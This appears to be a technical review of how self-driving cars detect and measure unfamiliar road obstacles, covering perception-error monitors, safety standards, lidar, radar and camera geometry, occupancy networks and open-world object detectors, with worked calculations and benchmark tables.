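In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) tested several monitors on real road images from BDD100K. Their own monitor learns readable rules that link conditions such as weather, time of day, brightness and contrast to the errors of a standard object detector. It sorted the training images into ten groups with similar conditions and marked two as unreliable. They excluded those conditions and then tested how well the monitors caught the remaining errors. The table shows the results per 10,000 images for dangerous errors, in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead.

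| Monitor | Dangerous errors caught | Dangerous errors missed | Needless flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 15 | 23 | 4,311 |
| Naive Bayes | 22 | 35 | 3,906 |
| Decision tree | 11 | 38 | 3,956 |
| Neural network | 48 | 9 | 7,686 |
| Salvi and colleagues' rules | 0 | 50 | 320 |

Salvi and colleagues' monitor raised by far the fewest needless flags, but it caught none of the dangerous errors. They conclude that it can protect the car without making it much less available, and argue that little room for improvement remained once they had excluded the unreliable conditions. However, the neural network caught most of the dangerous errors under the same conditions, though it needlessly flagged about three quarters of all images. Neither monitor would be useful in a car. The test images contained only about a dozen dangerous errors, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference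 in needless flags is clear.

Salvi and colleagues also describe a scenario in which a tracker retains a stopped car through eight missed detections and drops it after the ninth. Five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, a monitor would have 1.4 s (14 frames) from the first miss to prevent the crash.

### Rejecting one object or a whole scene

Salvi and colleagues' monitor evaluates the conditions in an image as a whole, while a score attached to a box applies to one object. The planner therefore gets very different information from the two kinds of rejection.

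When the system rejects one object, it keeps the rest of its description of the scene. The planner still has the lane markings, the other cars and the free space, so it can steer around the object or brake while tracking the traffic behind. The planner mainly needs the rejected object's distance and size, which may come from the laser scanner.

If the system rejects the whole scene, the planner loses the positions of the lanes and the other cars too. Braking to a stop from 15 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 2.5 s. During that time the car must steer using another sensor or the last image the system accepted, which soon goes out of date as the traffic moves.

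Rejecting the whole scene is better suited to conditions that affect everything in view, such as darkness or fog. These usually last longer than a single frame, so the system can average its score over several seconds and respond gradually, for example by slowing down or leaving the road at the next safe place. Hodge and colleagues distinguish between a car that has left its specified operating conditions and one that has met a rare case within them. The first car should end the trip or change its route, while the second needs to get past one object.

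### Smoke and floodwater

Some hazards, such as heavy smoke, are neither an unknown object nor a general loss of image quality. Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, described one case in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. On June 20, 2026, one of its empty robotaxis met heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene nobody had closed off with cones. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under the guidance of a remote employee, and the emergency crew blocked two of the three lanes with cones. Nobody was hurt.

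Zoox recalled the software in all 105 of its vehicles because it might fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke. The cause field in the filing is blank, so the filing does not show whether the software missed the smoke or detected it and responded wrongly. Zoox described the event as the only one of its kind and released an update on July 15. It had already strengthened its measures to keep vehicles away from active fires.

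The planner needed a signal that the road ahead was hidden and that the car should not enter, rather than a box, however accurate its position and size. Smoke has no firm edge, and a car can drive through it. The danger is what it hides, in this case an emergency scene. Given a box 6 m wide, the planner might treat the smoke as a solid obstacle and steer the car round it, towards people and hoses hidden from the system.

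The incident also shows that stopping has limits as a fallback. The vehicle stopped inside the fire scene, where a stationary car can obstruct the emergency crew. According to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026), the top US car safety official had complained a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers. Remote guidance helped only after the car had stopped and had time to wait for it.

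Flooded roads, the subject of a 2026 recall by the robotaxi company Waymo, raise a similar problem. A system could correctly measure the length and width of a sheet of water without knowing its depth, which determines whether the car can cross. Because the surface is flat, a method that looks for objects standing above the road may also find nothing. For both smoke and floodwater, the system has to recognise the particular condition or detect that it cannot see the road surface, and measuring an unnamed object does not do either.

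### What the safety standards require

The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A detector may ignore a sofa without malfunctioning, because it is working as it was trained to. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards of this kind.

As Borg and colleagues describe it, ISO 21448 requires developers to make dangerous behaviour less likely in both known and unknown scenarios. Developers first analyse the risks and test the system in known dangerous scenarios. They then search for dangerous scenarios they had not foreseen and add any they find to the known ones. Finally, they estimate how likely the system is to meet those still unknown. If the risk is too high, they must change the system and repeat the process.

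Estimating how often unforeseen dangerous scenarios occur can require a huge amount of driving. To be 95% confident that they occur less than once per million kilometres, a developer needs about 3 million kilometres of driving without one, assuming they occur at random. Esen and Liao cite an estimate that showing a highly automated car is safe from fatal accidents would take 6.62 billion test kilometres, and they call this kind of testing infeasible. Any major software update would also weaken the evidence from earlier driving.

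Testing before release is therefore not enough, and Haider and colleagues note that ISO 21448 emphasises continued assurance while the system is in use. They regard out-of-distribution detection as one way to handle unforeseen inputs. They also criticise the standard for being vague about how to find such inputs and how much risk is acceptable for a particular machine learning method.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is meant to apply the same principles more broadly to machine learning in road vehicles. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but lets the developer choose the technology. A developer could therefore argue for rejecting unknown objects, measuring them, or both, but would need evidence that the whole system responds safely. Borg and colleagues followed a process that required 34 separate items of evidence for SMIRK, even though its road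 was empty except for at most one pedestrian.

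## Measuring position and size from geometry

To brake for an unknown object or steer around it, a car's planner needs the object's distance and how much of the road it blocks. A detector trained on vehicles may get both wrong for a sofa. Geometric methods calculate them from the directions and travel times of light or radio waves, without a list of classes. These methods also fail, but often for physical reasons that engineers can predict.

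### Lidar

A lidar, or laser scanner, sends out pulses in known directions and times the echoes. A pulse takes about 200 billionths of a second to reach an object 30 m away and return. The delay and direction together give the position of one point on the object's surface. *LATTE* (2019) describes a tool for labelling laser scans. To find objects, the tool removes the ground points, groups the remaining points into clusters, and fits a box to each cluster.

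The system has to remove lidar points on the ground first, because they would otherwise connect all the objects standing on the road. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses an algorithm that does this by comparing each beam with the one below it. If the lidar is 2.2 m above the road and its beams are 0.2° apart, one beam might hit the road 29.3 m ahead. The next would hit the front of a sofa at 30 m, 5 cm above the road, and the one after that would hit it 15 cm up. The line between the first two points rises at about 4°, and the line between the last two is vertical. Because the angle changes by more than 10°, the algorithm classifies the third point as part of an obstacle and keeps every point above it.

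Clustering then depends on how close the remaining points are to each other. *FLIC* (2020) computes the distance D between two neighbouring points from their ranges a and b and the angle α between the beams:

D = √(a² + b² − 2ab · cos α)

If two neighboring beams 0.2° apart return ranges of 30.0 m and 30.1 m, the distance D between the points is about 0.15 m, so they probably belong to the same object. If the second range is 34 m, D is 4 m and the second point probably lies on something behind. *Towards Unsupervised Object Detection From LiDAR Point Clouds* (2023) uses a density rule instead. It starts a cluster around any point with at least eight points within 0.4 m, then fits the tightest box it can around each cluster.

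Neither rule requires the object's class, but both make mistakes that a person would not. Someone standing 0.3 m from a parked van may be grouped into the van's cluster. The box also covers only the surfaces that the laser reached, so the box for a sofa seen from the front can be almost flat.

Bansal and colleagues argue that a car can avoid hitting an object without a complete bounding box. It needs the distance to the nearest part of the object and a line on the road that it must not cross. The object's height matters only if the car might fit underneath. They consider it dangerous to overestimate the distance but not to underestimate it, at least for avoiding that object. An underestimate can still make the car brake needlessly in front of other traffic.

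They tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of driving recordings. Counted frame by frame, the scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that the car could have hit. To pass, the algorithm had to cover at least 75% of an obstacle's width and place it no more than 10 cm plus 5% too far away. It passed for 7,402. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and blamed 153 on label boxes that were too large or misplaced. In the last ten, the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes. That leaves no missed obstacles, a very good result even though the researchers judged the disputed cases themselves. However, the count doesn't include false alarms, and labelled road users such as cars and pedestrians are easier to detect than debris.

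Clustering also helps with unknown objects only if it runs on the whole scan. *Zeus* (2020), which describes a student-built self-driving car, clusters only the laser points inside boxes that an image detector draws on the camera image. If the detector doesn't draw a box around a sofa, the clustering step won't measure it.

### Radar and stereo cameras

Radar measures distance in the same way, using radio waves. It also measures speed in a single reading, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo. For a closing speed v and a wavelength λ, the shift is

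Δf = 2v/λ.

At a wavelength of 3.9 mm, typical of car radar, a closing speed of 15 m/s produces a Doppler shift of about 7,700 Hz. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s, the object straight ahead must be standing still. A conventional lidar has to compare two frames to detect this. Radar measures only motion towards or away from the sensor, so a deer crossing the road at right angles appears almost stationary.

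Radar can have a longer range than lidar. In a scan shown in *Radar-Only Off-Road Local Navigation* (2023), the radar detected a barrier 80 m away, while the farthest lidar points were at 40 m. But radar measures shape more coarsely. In small areas, the radar height map differed from the lidar height map by more than 1 m.

A pair of cameras measures distance by comparing two views. A nearby point shifts more between the left and right images than a distant one. If the focal length is f pixels, the cameras are B metres apart and the shift is d pixels, the distance is

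Z = fB/d.

With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 m, a point 30 m away shifts by 10 pixels. An error of Δd in the shift changes the distance by about

ΔZ = Z² · Δd/(fB).

An error of a quarter of a pixel therefore shifts the distance estimate by 0.75 m at 30 m and by 3 m at 60 m. Doubling the distance quadruples the error. Bansal and colleagues chose lidar partly because its error grows only in proportion to distance. Once the distance Z is known, an object w pixels wide has a real width of wZ/f. A sofa 67 pixels wide at 30 m is about 2 m across.

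### One camera on a flat road

A single camera has no second view to compare, but it can use the road. On a flat road, the place where an object touches the ground appears lower in the image the closer it is. If the camera is h metres above the road and the object's base is y pixels below the horizon, similar triangles give

Z = fh/y.

With f = 1,000, h = 1.5 m and y = 50, the object is 30 m away. If it is 40 pixels tall in the image, its real height is 40 × 30/1,000 = 1.2 m. The software needs to find the horizon and the object's lower edge, but it does not need to classify the object.

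If the object's lower edge is instead 0.5 m above the road, as with the body of a trailer whose wheels are hidden in shadow, the edge is only 1 m below the camera and y falls to 1,000 × 1/30 = 33.3 pixels. The formula, which is correct only for an edge that touches the road, then gives a distance of 1,000 × 1.5/33.3 = 45 m instead of the true 30 m. The height estimate increases in proportion, from 1.2 m to 1.8 m.

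With the same delay and brakes as before, the car needs 26.25 m to stop from 15 m/s. The planner calculates that it has 18.75 m to spare, or 1.25 s, but the true margin is 3.75 m, or 0.25 s. The estimate remains 1.5 times the true distance as the car gets closer. If the planner waits to brake until the estimate falls to 26.25 m, the object is 17.5 m away and the car hits it at about 10 m/s (37 km/h).

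A slope has the same effect. If the road rises by 0.5 m over the 30 m, a gradient of under 2%, an object standing on it also appears to be 45 m away. Camera tilt also causes errors. If braking makes the car's nose dip by 1°, the whole scene moves up by about 17 pixels, and software that still uses the old horizon position will place a sofa at 46 m instead of 30 m. Networks that estimate depth from a single image don't need the flat-road formula, but they rely on what they learned in training.

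### Surfaces, slopes and weather

Bansal and colleagues assume that every laser beam that hits a solid object within range produces a measurable echo, except when the surface is extremely absorbent, reflective or transparent. A matt black object may return too little light, while a mirror sends the pulse elsewhere. Glass lets most of the pulse through, so the scanner may measure the wall behind a glass door and record the door as empty space. Stereo cameras also have trouble with glass, because its reflections differ between the two views, and with plain walls, which offer few distinct points to match. Radar gets strong echoes from metal but much weaker ones from foam, fabric and wood, the main materials of a sofa.

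Thin objects can fall between lidar beams. According to *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), an object must be about 17 cm wide to guarantee that the Waymo lidar hits it at 75 m. With the same beam spacing, the minimum width at 30 m is about 7 cm. A thin sheet lying parallel to the beams is undetectable at any distance. The gaps between beams are usually wider vertically, and they also affect clustering. *Estimation of Closest In-Path Vehicle (CIPV) by Low-Channel LiDAR and Camera Sensor* (2021) used a 16-beam lidar and found that distant points on one object tended not to join into one cluster. If such beams are 2° apart, the gap at 30 m is about 1 m, so a 1.2 m sofa gets only one or two rows of points.

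Slopes cause errors in the ground-removal step. With a threshold of 10°, the algorithm treats any surface that rises more gently as road, including a sheet of plywood with one edge slightly raised, and treats a steep ramp as an obstacle. *Towards Multi-Object Detection and Tracking in Urban Scenario under Uncertainties* (2018) handles uneven roads by dividing the scan into cells and following the ground height from one cell to the next, but its own illustration of the ground-removal steps marks a false classification. *ACZ-GSeg* (2026) still names sparse distant points and undulating ground as reasons why existing methods fail to remove all of the road.

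Rain, fog and snow scatter laser pulses, which shortens a lidar's range and creates false points (*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, 2026). A car may therefore miss a real object in fog or brake for a cloud of spray behind a lorry. Bansal and colleagues estimate, as a rule of thumb, that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The Waymo lidar would then reach 7.5 m in haze, and the car would have to stay below about 7 m/s (25 km/h) to stop in time. This is probably much too pessimistic. The rule assumes that only losses in the air limit the range, but in clear weather an echo weakens mainly because the light spreads out on its way back.

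Radar works much better in fog and smoke because its waves are far longer than the droplets and particles, so it is a good backup for finding a solid object behind smoke. But it may not detect the smoke itself, which in the Zoox incident was the sign that the vehicle should stay away.

### Small debris

*Lost and Found* (2016), a study of small road hazards, cites an American Automobile Association report that attributes 25,000 crashes a year to road debris. Much debris is lower than a sofa, and the algorithm can mistake such low objects for road. At 50 m, the beams of the lidar with 0.2° spacing are about 17 cm apart on an upright surface, so at most one of them hits an object 15 cm tall. If that beam hits 10 cm above the road, the beam below it reaches the road about 1.7 m nearer the lidar. The line between the two points then rises at only 3°, so the algorithm removes the point on the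 object as road.

Two hits on an upright surface are always enough to detect it, but this lidar is certain to get two only within about 21 m, and the car needs 26 m to stop from 15 m/s. Bansal and colleagues calculate a minimum detectable height of less than 0.5 m everywhere within the Waymo lidar's 75 m range. That limit is low enough to include a sofa, but it excludes bricks, tyres lying flat and many fallen branches.

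Adding a camera to a lidar helps detect small obstacles. In *LiDAR guided Small obstacle Segmentation*, Singh, Kamireddypalli and colleagues (2020) combined a camera with a sparse lidar and detected 73% of the small obstacles in their test at distances of up to 50 m. They also show examples of obstacles under 15 cm tall outlined correctly at 50 m. Their method is only partly geometric, because it feeds evidence from the lidar to a network trained on images in which people had marked small obstacles. Debris that looks unlike those training examples could be harder to detect.

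The range a sensor needs depends on the machine's stopping distance. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) calculates that its lidar is certain to detect a reflective strip 5 cm wide only within 3.6 m, and tests closely matched this figure. That range is enough for the orchard vehicle, which stops within 1.4 m, but would be too short for a vehicle on a road.

### Occupancy grids

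Clustering requires deciding which points form an object. An occupancy grid avoids that decision by dividing space into cells and estimating whether each one is filled. Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes built such maps from sonar readings in 1985. With a laser, the cells the beam passes through are probably free, and the cell that returns the echo is probably filled. The cells behind it remain unobserved, so a planner can avoid treating the space behind a sofa as clear road.

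The grid combines uncertain readings by multiplying odds. If a reading on its own would give a cell a probability p of being filled, then

new odds = old odds × p/(1 − p).

A cell that starts at even odds and receives three readings with p = 0.7 reaches odds of 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 93%. The calculation treats the readings as independent, so it overstates the probability if the same reflection causes all three. *Occ3D* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the classical method also needs a range sensor and assumes that nothing moves.

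### Occupancy networks and leftover objects

An occupancy network learns to predict which cells of a three-dimensional grid are occupied, usually from camera images alone, and gives each occupied cell a class. Tian and colleagues created a widely used benchmark for this task from two collections of driving recordings, nuScenes and Waymo. The nuScenes version covers a space 80 m long, 80 m wide and 6.4 m high, divided into 640,000 cells that are 0.4 m on each side. A sofa 2 m wide, 1.2 m tall and 0.8 m deep fills about 30 of them.

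Objects outside the named classes, such as a dustbin, a shopping cart or a flying banner, go into an extra class called "general objects" ("others" in the results). Tian and colleagues consider these objects rare, but they think detecting them is essential for safety because ordinary detectors usually miss them.

The usual score is intersection over union (IoU). For each class, it divides the number of cells that the network labels correctly by the number that belong to the class in either the network's output or the true labels. The table shows IoU in percent for Tian's network, CTF-Occ, and two recent networks from *CGOcc* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) and *Dr.Occ* (2026). The "Filled or free" score ignores the classes.

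| Network | Others | Pedestrians | Cars | Drivable road | Average of 17 classes | Filled or free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Occ (2023) | 8.1 | 22.7 | 42.2 | 53.3 | 28.5 | 51.2 |
| CGOcc (2026) | 10.5 | 18.8 | 47.8 | 63.8 | 31.1 | 56.3 |
| Dr.Occ (2026) | 14.9 | 31.0 | 55.1 | 81.1 | 43.4 | 72.9 |

Cars score much higher than leftover objects in every row, although the rows are not a controlled comparison because the networks differ in their inputs and training. The gap is similar among the six earlier networks listed in *Seeing 3D Occupancy Through Scene-Adaptive Projection* (2026), which score between 5% and 12% for others and between 42% and 56% for cars. On the Waymo version, CTF-Occ scored 6.3% for general objects and 28.1% for vehicles.

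A network can score this low without overlooking 85% or 90% of unfamiliar objects. If it marks the cells of a shopping cart as "bicycle", its score for "others" falls, but the planner still receives those cells as filled. Small errors of position also lower the score sharply. If the network places the 30-cell sofa one cell too far away, 15 cells overlap out of a combined 45, for an IoU of 33%, although an error of 0.4 m would rarely matter for braking. The filled-or-free score doesn't show how many unfamiliar objects are overlooked either, because roads, buildings and vegetation fill far more cells than dustbins do. A more useful measure for a planner would be the share of leftover objects for which the network marks at least some cells as filled, at roughly the right distance.

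Some evidence suggests that naming is a large part of the problem. Adding the *Dr.Occ* modules to an existing network raised its score for the "others" category from 8.2% to 14.9%, while its filled-or-free score rose only from 70.4% to 72.9%. But the networks also learned from labelled examples of these leftover objects, so a sofa in the road, which may resemble none of them, is a harder test.

Researchers have little incentive to improve results on the "others" class, which makes up only one seventeenth of the average. *DualPathOcc* (2026) averaged 37.4%, against 37.0% for the best comparable network, while doing worse on "others". *LetOccVote* (2026) notes that some methods leave "others" out of the average because the class is not well defined. Label sets for the same nuScenes recordings also differ in how they handle objects that fit no named class. *SuperOcc* (2026) describes one set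 with an "unknown" class, which *GPOcc++* (2026) calls "noise", and the set used by *SPOT-Occ* (2026) has only named classes and empty space.

A camera-based occupancy network also lacks the main advantage of the geometric methods, because it has to learn distance from training data. CGOcc starts from another network's depth estimates. When its developers replaced those estimates with a uniform depth and retrained it, its score for telling filled space from free space fell from 56.3% to 51.4%. An occupancy grid built from laser echoes doesn't rely on learned distance, but it still cannot detect a clean pane of glass.

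## Learned detectors that locate and measure unfamiliar objects

Laser points show where surfaces are, but simple rules for clustering them often merge two objects or split one. A neural network could instead learn what objects in general look like, and draw a box round a sofa even if "sofa" is not one of its classes. Ordinary detectors learn this only partly, because their training also teaches them to ignore objects that people left unlabelled.

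### How training suppresses unlabelled objects

During training, a standard detector such as Faster R-CNN examines many candidate boxes in each image. For candidate i it outputs a probability p_i that the box holds an object, and training compares this with a target p_i*. Huang, Geiger and Zhang (2022), in *GOOD*, write the loss as

L = (1/N_cls) · Σ_all L_cls(p_i, p_i*) + (1/N_reg) · Σ_known L_reg(t_i, t_i*)

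The second sum compares the predicted box t_i with the true box t_i*, and covers only the candidates that match a labelled object. The first sum covers all candidates. Its target is 1 for a match and 0 for everything else, so an unlabelled sofa has the same target as a patch of asphalt. The usual loss for a candidate with target 0 is −ln(1 − p). This is 1.6 if the network gives the sofa a probability of 0.8 and 0.1 if it gives a probability of 0.1, so training pushes the sofa's score down.

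Kim, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Open-World Object Proposals without Learning to Classify*, measured how much of the problem this explains. They trained Faster R-CNN to find objects of 20 of the 80 classes in MS-COCO, without naming them, and tested it on the other 60. Its 100 best boxes per image covered 25.5% of the objects, averaged over strict and lenient requirements for overlap. This figure, called average recall, rose only to 28.7% when they used the hidden labels to keep every object of the 60 classes out of the background examples. The classifier evidently learns what its 20 classes look like even when nothing penalises it for finding others.

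### Scoring how well a box fits

Kim and colleagues' remedy, the Object Localization Network (OLN), has no classifier. For each candidate it estimates how well the box fits an object, using two numbers. Centredness, c, is high when the candidate lies near the middle of an object. The other number, b, is the intersection over union of the predicted and true boxes. The final score is

s = √(c · b),

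so a box with c = 0.9 and b = 0.7 scores 0.79. The network learns centredness only from candidates that overlap a labelled object by more than 0.3, and it never receives an example of background. An unlabelled sofa in a training image therefore does no harm.

OLN's average recall on the 60 unseen classes was 32.7%. When Kim and colleagues added a classifier back at both stages of the network, recall fell to 26.5%, almost as low as Faster R-CNN's.

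A limit of 100 boxes per image is generous, and false boxes do not lower recall. MS-COCO's incomplete labels make false boxes hard to count, so Kim and colleagues labeled all 1,277 objects in 109 images of robots working over cluttered bins. Average precision, which falls when false boxes rank above real objects, was 24.6% for OLN and 10.7% for Faster R-CNN. OLN also boxed the handle and head of a cleaning brush as two objects, an error that clustering makes too, although a car would still brake for a sofa split into two boxes.

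Familiar objects remain much easier to find. In Huang and colleagues' tests, OLN recalled 58.4% of the objects in its 20 training classes and 33.2% of those in the 60 unseen classes. A detector trained on all 80 classes recalled 52.6% of the objects in those 60, so they are not much harder in themselves. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2022) attributes OLN's remaining bias toward known classes to its training examples, which all come from those classes. Saito, Hu and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* that OLN also needs a carefully chosen overlap threshold.

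### Labels for the objects that people left out

Another approach is to find the unlabelled objects in the training images and add them as examples. Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, made this part of a larger task. Their detector labels unfamiliar objects "unknown", people later name some of them, and the detector learns the new classes while keeping the old ones, which is difficult. When an ordinary detector learned a second group of classes, its average precision on the first fell from 56% to 4%. Further training on a balanced set of examples restored it to 51%.

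A detector of this kind can get examples of unknown objects by labeling its own training images. *Open World Object Detection* (2024), a survey, describes how the detector takes the boxes with the highest objectness scores, discards those that match a known object, and labels the rest "unknown". But the objectness score is learned from known classes, so it tends to select objects that resemble them, and the detector then learns to find more objects like those.

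Joseph and colleagues' detector confused fewer unknown objects with known classes than Faster R-CNN did. Its final step is based on energy scores and needs a validation set with labelled unknown objects. *Open World DETR* (2022) reports that a version without this step recalled only 4.9% of unknown objects, with an average precision of 56% on known ones. A later design, OW-DETR, recalled 7.5%. According to *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022), the original detector also kept training on the validation set. Without this extra training, its precision on known classes fell from 58% to 54%, and it misclassified many known objects as unknown.

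GOOD, a method by Huang and colleagues, takes its extra labels from shape instead of appearance. They observe that a model trained on cars will probably find trucks but not sandwiches. But cars and sandwiches both stand out from the surface behind them, and this is visible in a depth map even though their colours and textures differ.

GOOD first runs every training image through an existing network that estimates either depth or the direction each surface faces. A second network learns to find the labelled objects in the resulting maps, then proposes other objects. GOOD discards proposals that overlap a labelled object and adds the best one, two or three from each image to the training labels. An OLN detector then learns from the original colour images with both sets of labels. The detector doesn't need the maps when it runs, so GOOD adds no computing in the car.

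The table shows average recall on classes that had no labels in training, first when 20 classes were labelled and then when only "person" was. Self-training follows the same steps as GOOD but proposes the extra objects from the colour images.

| Detector | 20 labelled classes | "Person" only |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 27.3% | 12.2% |
| OLN | 33.2% | 16.5% |
| Self-training on colour images | 37.4% | 18.7% |
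| GOOD | 39.3% | 25.9% |
| Faster R-CNN trained on all 80 classes | 52.6% | 53.4% |

With 20 labelled classes, most of GOOD's advantage over OLN comes from adding extra labels of any kind, and depth contributes only two points, compared with seven when one class is labelled. Many driving datasets label between four and ten classes, so depth would probably contribute between two and seven points for a car.

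Depth maps lose small objects such as knives and clocks. With 20 labelled classes, GOOD recalled 62% of large unseen objects, 48% of medium ones and 22% of small ones. The sofa in the earlier camera example, 67 pixels wide at 30 m, would count as medium. A 30 cm wide box at the same distance would be 10 pixels wide and count as small.

### Occupied boxes on the road

Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024), in *UNCOVER*, adapted a fast driving detector. They argue that overlooking a dangerous object can be worse than misnaming it, because a planner may well respond in a similar way to the wrong name. They also think that box fit is a poor sign of an unfamiliar object, since a detector will often fit such an object badly. Their network predicts a more forgiving quantity, the share of the predicted box that labelled objects cover:

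occupancy = area(predicted box ∩ all true boxes) / area(predicted box)

A predicted box with an area of 100 might contain two separate cars, each with a true box of area 40. Its intersection over union with either car is only 0.4, but its occupancy, the share of its area covered by objects, is 0.8. Although the box fits neither car, the occupancy score reflects that most of it is filled by objects, which is the first information a planner needs.

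UNCOVER also adds an "unknown" class, trained on labelled objects from large collections of everyday photographs. Training tiles these photographs together with road images and blends them into the road images. At run time, the detector normally discards boxes with a low class score, but it keeps them as "unknown" if their predicted occupancy is high enough.

Both additions helped UNCOVER find unknown objects. The main test used images taken from cars in European cities, from the Cityscapes collection. The unknown objects included bins, buggies and trailers, many of them small and half hidden. UNCOVER found 15.7% of them, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the object by at least half. It found 13.6% without the extra class and 8.4% without the occupancy score. In Du and colleagues' experiment, an extra class had made detection much worse. One likely reason is that their examples were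 boxes mined automatically from video, while people had marked the examples for UNCOVER. UNCOVER's average precision on known classes was 35.9%, almost the same as the unmodified detector's 36.0%.

Schmarje and colleagues counted false positives only on the road surface, where every object had a label. The rate on Cityscapes was 6.0 per thousand with the occupancy score and 21.3 without it. The test keeps the 100 best "unknown" boxes in each image, so these rates do not measure needless stops per kilometre.

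Many of the false boxes surrounded shadows, road markings and other flat patterns. Schmarje and colleagues remove some of these with a depth map from a pair of cameras. The depth of a road surface changes continuously up the image, while the front of an upright object stays at nearly the same distance. The filter keeps a box if at least 30% of its pixels show almost no change in depth. This cut the false-positive rate on Cityscapes from 6.0 to 4.6 per thousand without reducing recall. Distant objects pass the filter automatically because their depth changes are too small to measure. The filter would probably remove a sheet of plywood lying flat nearby, because its depth changes in the same way as the road's.

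### Does very broad training make unknown objects rarer?

An open-vocabulary detector takes its class list as text when it runs. It has learned from a very large collection to connect words with image regions, so a user can ask for "stroller" or "ladder" without further training. Schmarje and colleagues compared UNCOVER with two such detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World. They gave the detectors 57 names beyond the known classes, some suggested by a language model as things a car might meet and others taken from Cityscapes' definitions.

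The second set of unknown objects in the table comes from Fishyscapes Lost and Found, which contains small items of lost cargo on the road.

| Detector | Frames per second | Known classes, average precision | Unknown objects found, Cityscapes | Unknown objects found, lost cargo | False positives per thousand, lost cargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNCOVER | 26 | 35.9% | 15.7% | 58.6% | 11.1 |
| YOLO-World | 31 | 22.1% | 12.2% | 33.7% | 60.8 |
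| Grounding DINO | 6 | 32.8% | 30.5% | 74.0% | 8.8 |

Grounding DINO found the most unknown objects and had the fewest false positives, so broad training clearly helps. But it runs at only six frames a second, so one image takes about 0.17 s. That is two thirds of the 0.25 s that was available to decide about an object 30 m ahead of a car moving at 15 m/s. The frame rate is for a graphics processor released in 2017, and newer hardware would shorten the delay.

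The list of names is a more lasting problem. It included "helicopter", "lost clothing" and "street art installation", but not "sofa" or "mattress". General entries such as "road obstacle" may catch some of the objects the list omits. Relying on these entries again requires the detector to recognise objects in general, though it has been trained on more data.

Strollers, dogs and traffic cones are common in photographs on the web, and a detector trained on the web has probably seen thousands of each. This helps carmakers, because most objects on roads are ordinary. The results are weaker evidence of how well such a detector would find objects that are rare everywhere, such as a crushed trailer or a load of pipes bent by a crash. Even Grounding DINO missed about a quarter of the lost cargo and more than two thirds of the unknown objects in Cityscapes. Its boxes also mark only where an object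 appears in the image, so another component would have to supply the distance.

### Unknown objects in laser scans

A lidar supplies the distance, so a network only has to decide which points belong together. Wong and colleagues first assign points to known objects and then group the ones left over. Their network turns every point into a feature vector φ, and gives each detected object a prototype, with a mean vector μ and a spread σ. With F numbers in each vector, the score for assigning a point to an object is

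−‖φ − μ‖² / (2σ²) − (F/2) · log σ²

A point is assigned to the object for which it scores highest, unless a learned constant U is higher than all of its scores, in which case the point is labeled unknown. If σ is 1, a point at distance 1 from a car's prototype scores −0.5 and a point at distance 4 scores −8. With U = −3, the first point is assigned to the car and the second is labeled unknown.

The leftover points form clusters according to a distance that mixes position x with the learned features:

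d² = β · ‖x_i − x_j‖² + (1 − β) · ‖φ_i − φ_j‖²

Suppose a mattress is 0.3 m from a skip and β is 0.5. If the features of the closest points on the two objects differ by 2, d between those points is about 1.4. For two points on the mattress that are also 0.3 m apart, but whose features differ by only 0.2, d is about 0.25. A clustering limit of 0.4 separates the mattress from the skip, which a rule based on position alone would not do.

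On scans from North American cities, the network found unknown objects less reliably than known ones but outlined them almost as accurately. Its recognition score, which reflects how reliably it picks out separate objects, was 71% for unknown objects and 84% for known ones. The outlines of the objects it picked out overlapped the true ones by an average of 92.5% and 96.6%, respectively. The training scans came from the same collection and also contained unlabelled objects. On a separate set of rare scenes, the recognition score was 66.5%.

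*ElC-OIS* (2023) also clusters the points that a known-class network leaves unassigned, and warns that a network's learned idea of an object may fit only known objects. *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2025) instead trains a network to output high uncertainty in unknown regions, then uses it to identify unknown objects. The paper reports better results than earlier methods of its kind.

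Detectors that draw boxes directly do much worse. In *HD-OOD3D*, Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2024) trained CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, on 15 classes from the Argoverse 2 driving dataset. They treated 11 rare classes as unknown, including strollers, wheelchairs, dogs and school buses. At their chosen confidence threshold, the detector placed a box within 2 m of 26% of the unknown objects and 51% of the known ones. A much lower threshold raised these figures to 39% and 55% but produced more false boxes. On nuScenes, whose scans are sparser, the detector found 13% of the unknown objects and 45% of the known ones.

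These figures may overstate the detector's performance, because a person is often within 2 m of a dog, and a box drawn for one can count as finding the other.

HD-OOD3D then adds a small network that scores how unfamiliar the object in each box is. Its FPR95 was 51%, meaning it accepted about half of the unknown objects it scored as known. Out of 100 unknown objects, the complete system would flag about 13, give about 13 the name of a known class, and leave 74 without a box. The network reached 51% after training on labelled examples of the unknown classes. With automatic labels instead, its FPR95 rose to 68%. Soum-Fontez and colleagues call current performance far from good enough for use on robots.

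### Distance from a single camera

In 2019, Tom van Dijk and Guido de Croon studied how networks estimate depth from a single road image. They changed the size and the position of objects in the images separately. The networks relied mainly on how low an object stood in the image and made little use of its apparent size. They had in effect learned something close to the flat-road formula. As with that formula, a small change in the camera's pitch caused errors in their distance estimates, because the networks only partly corrected for it.

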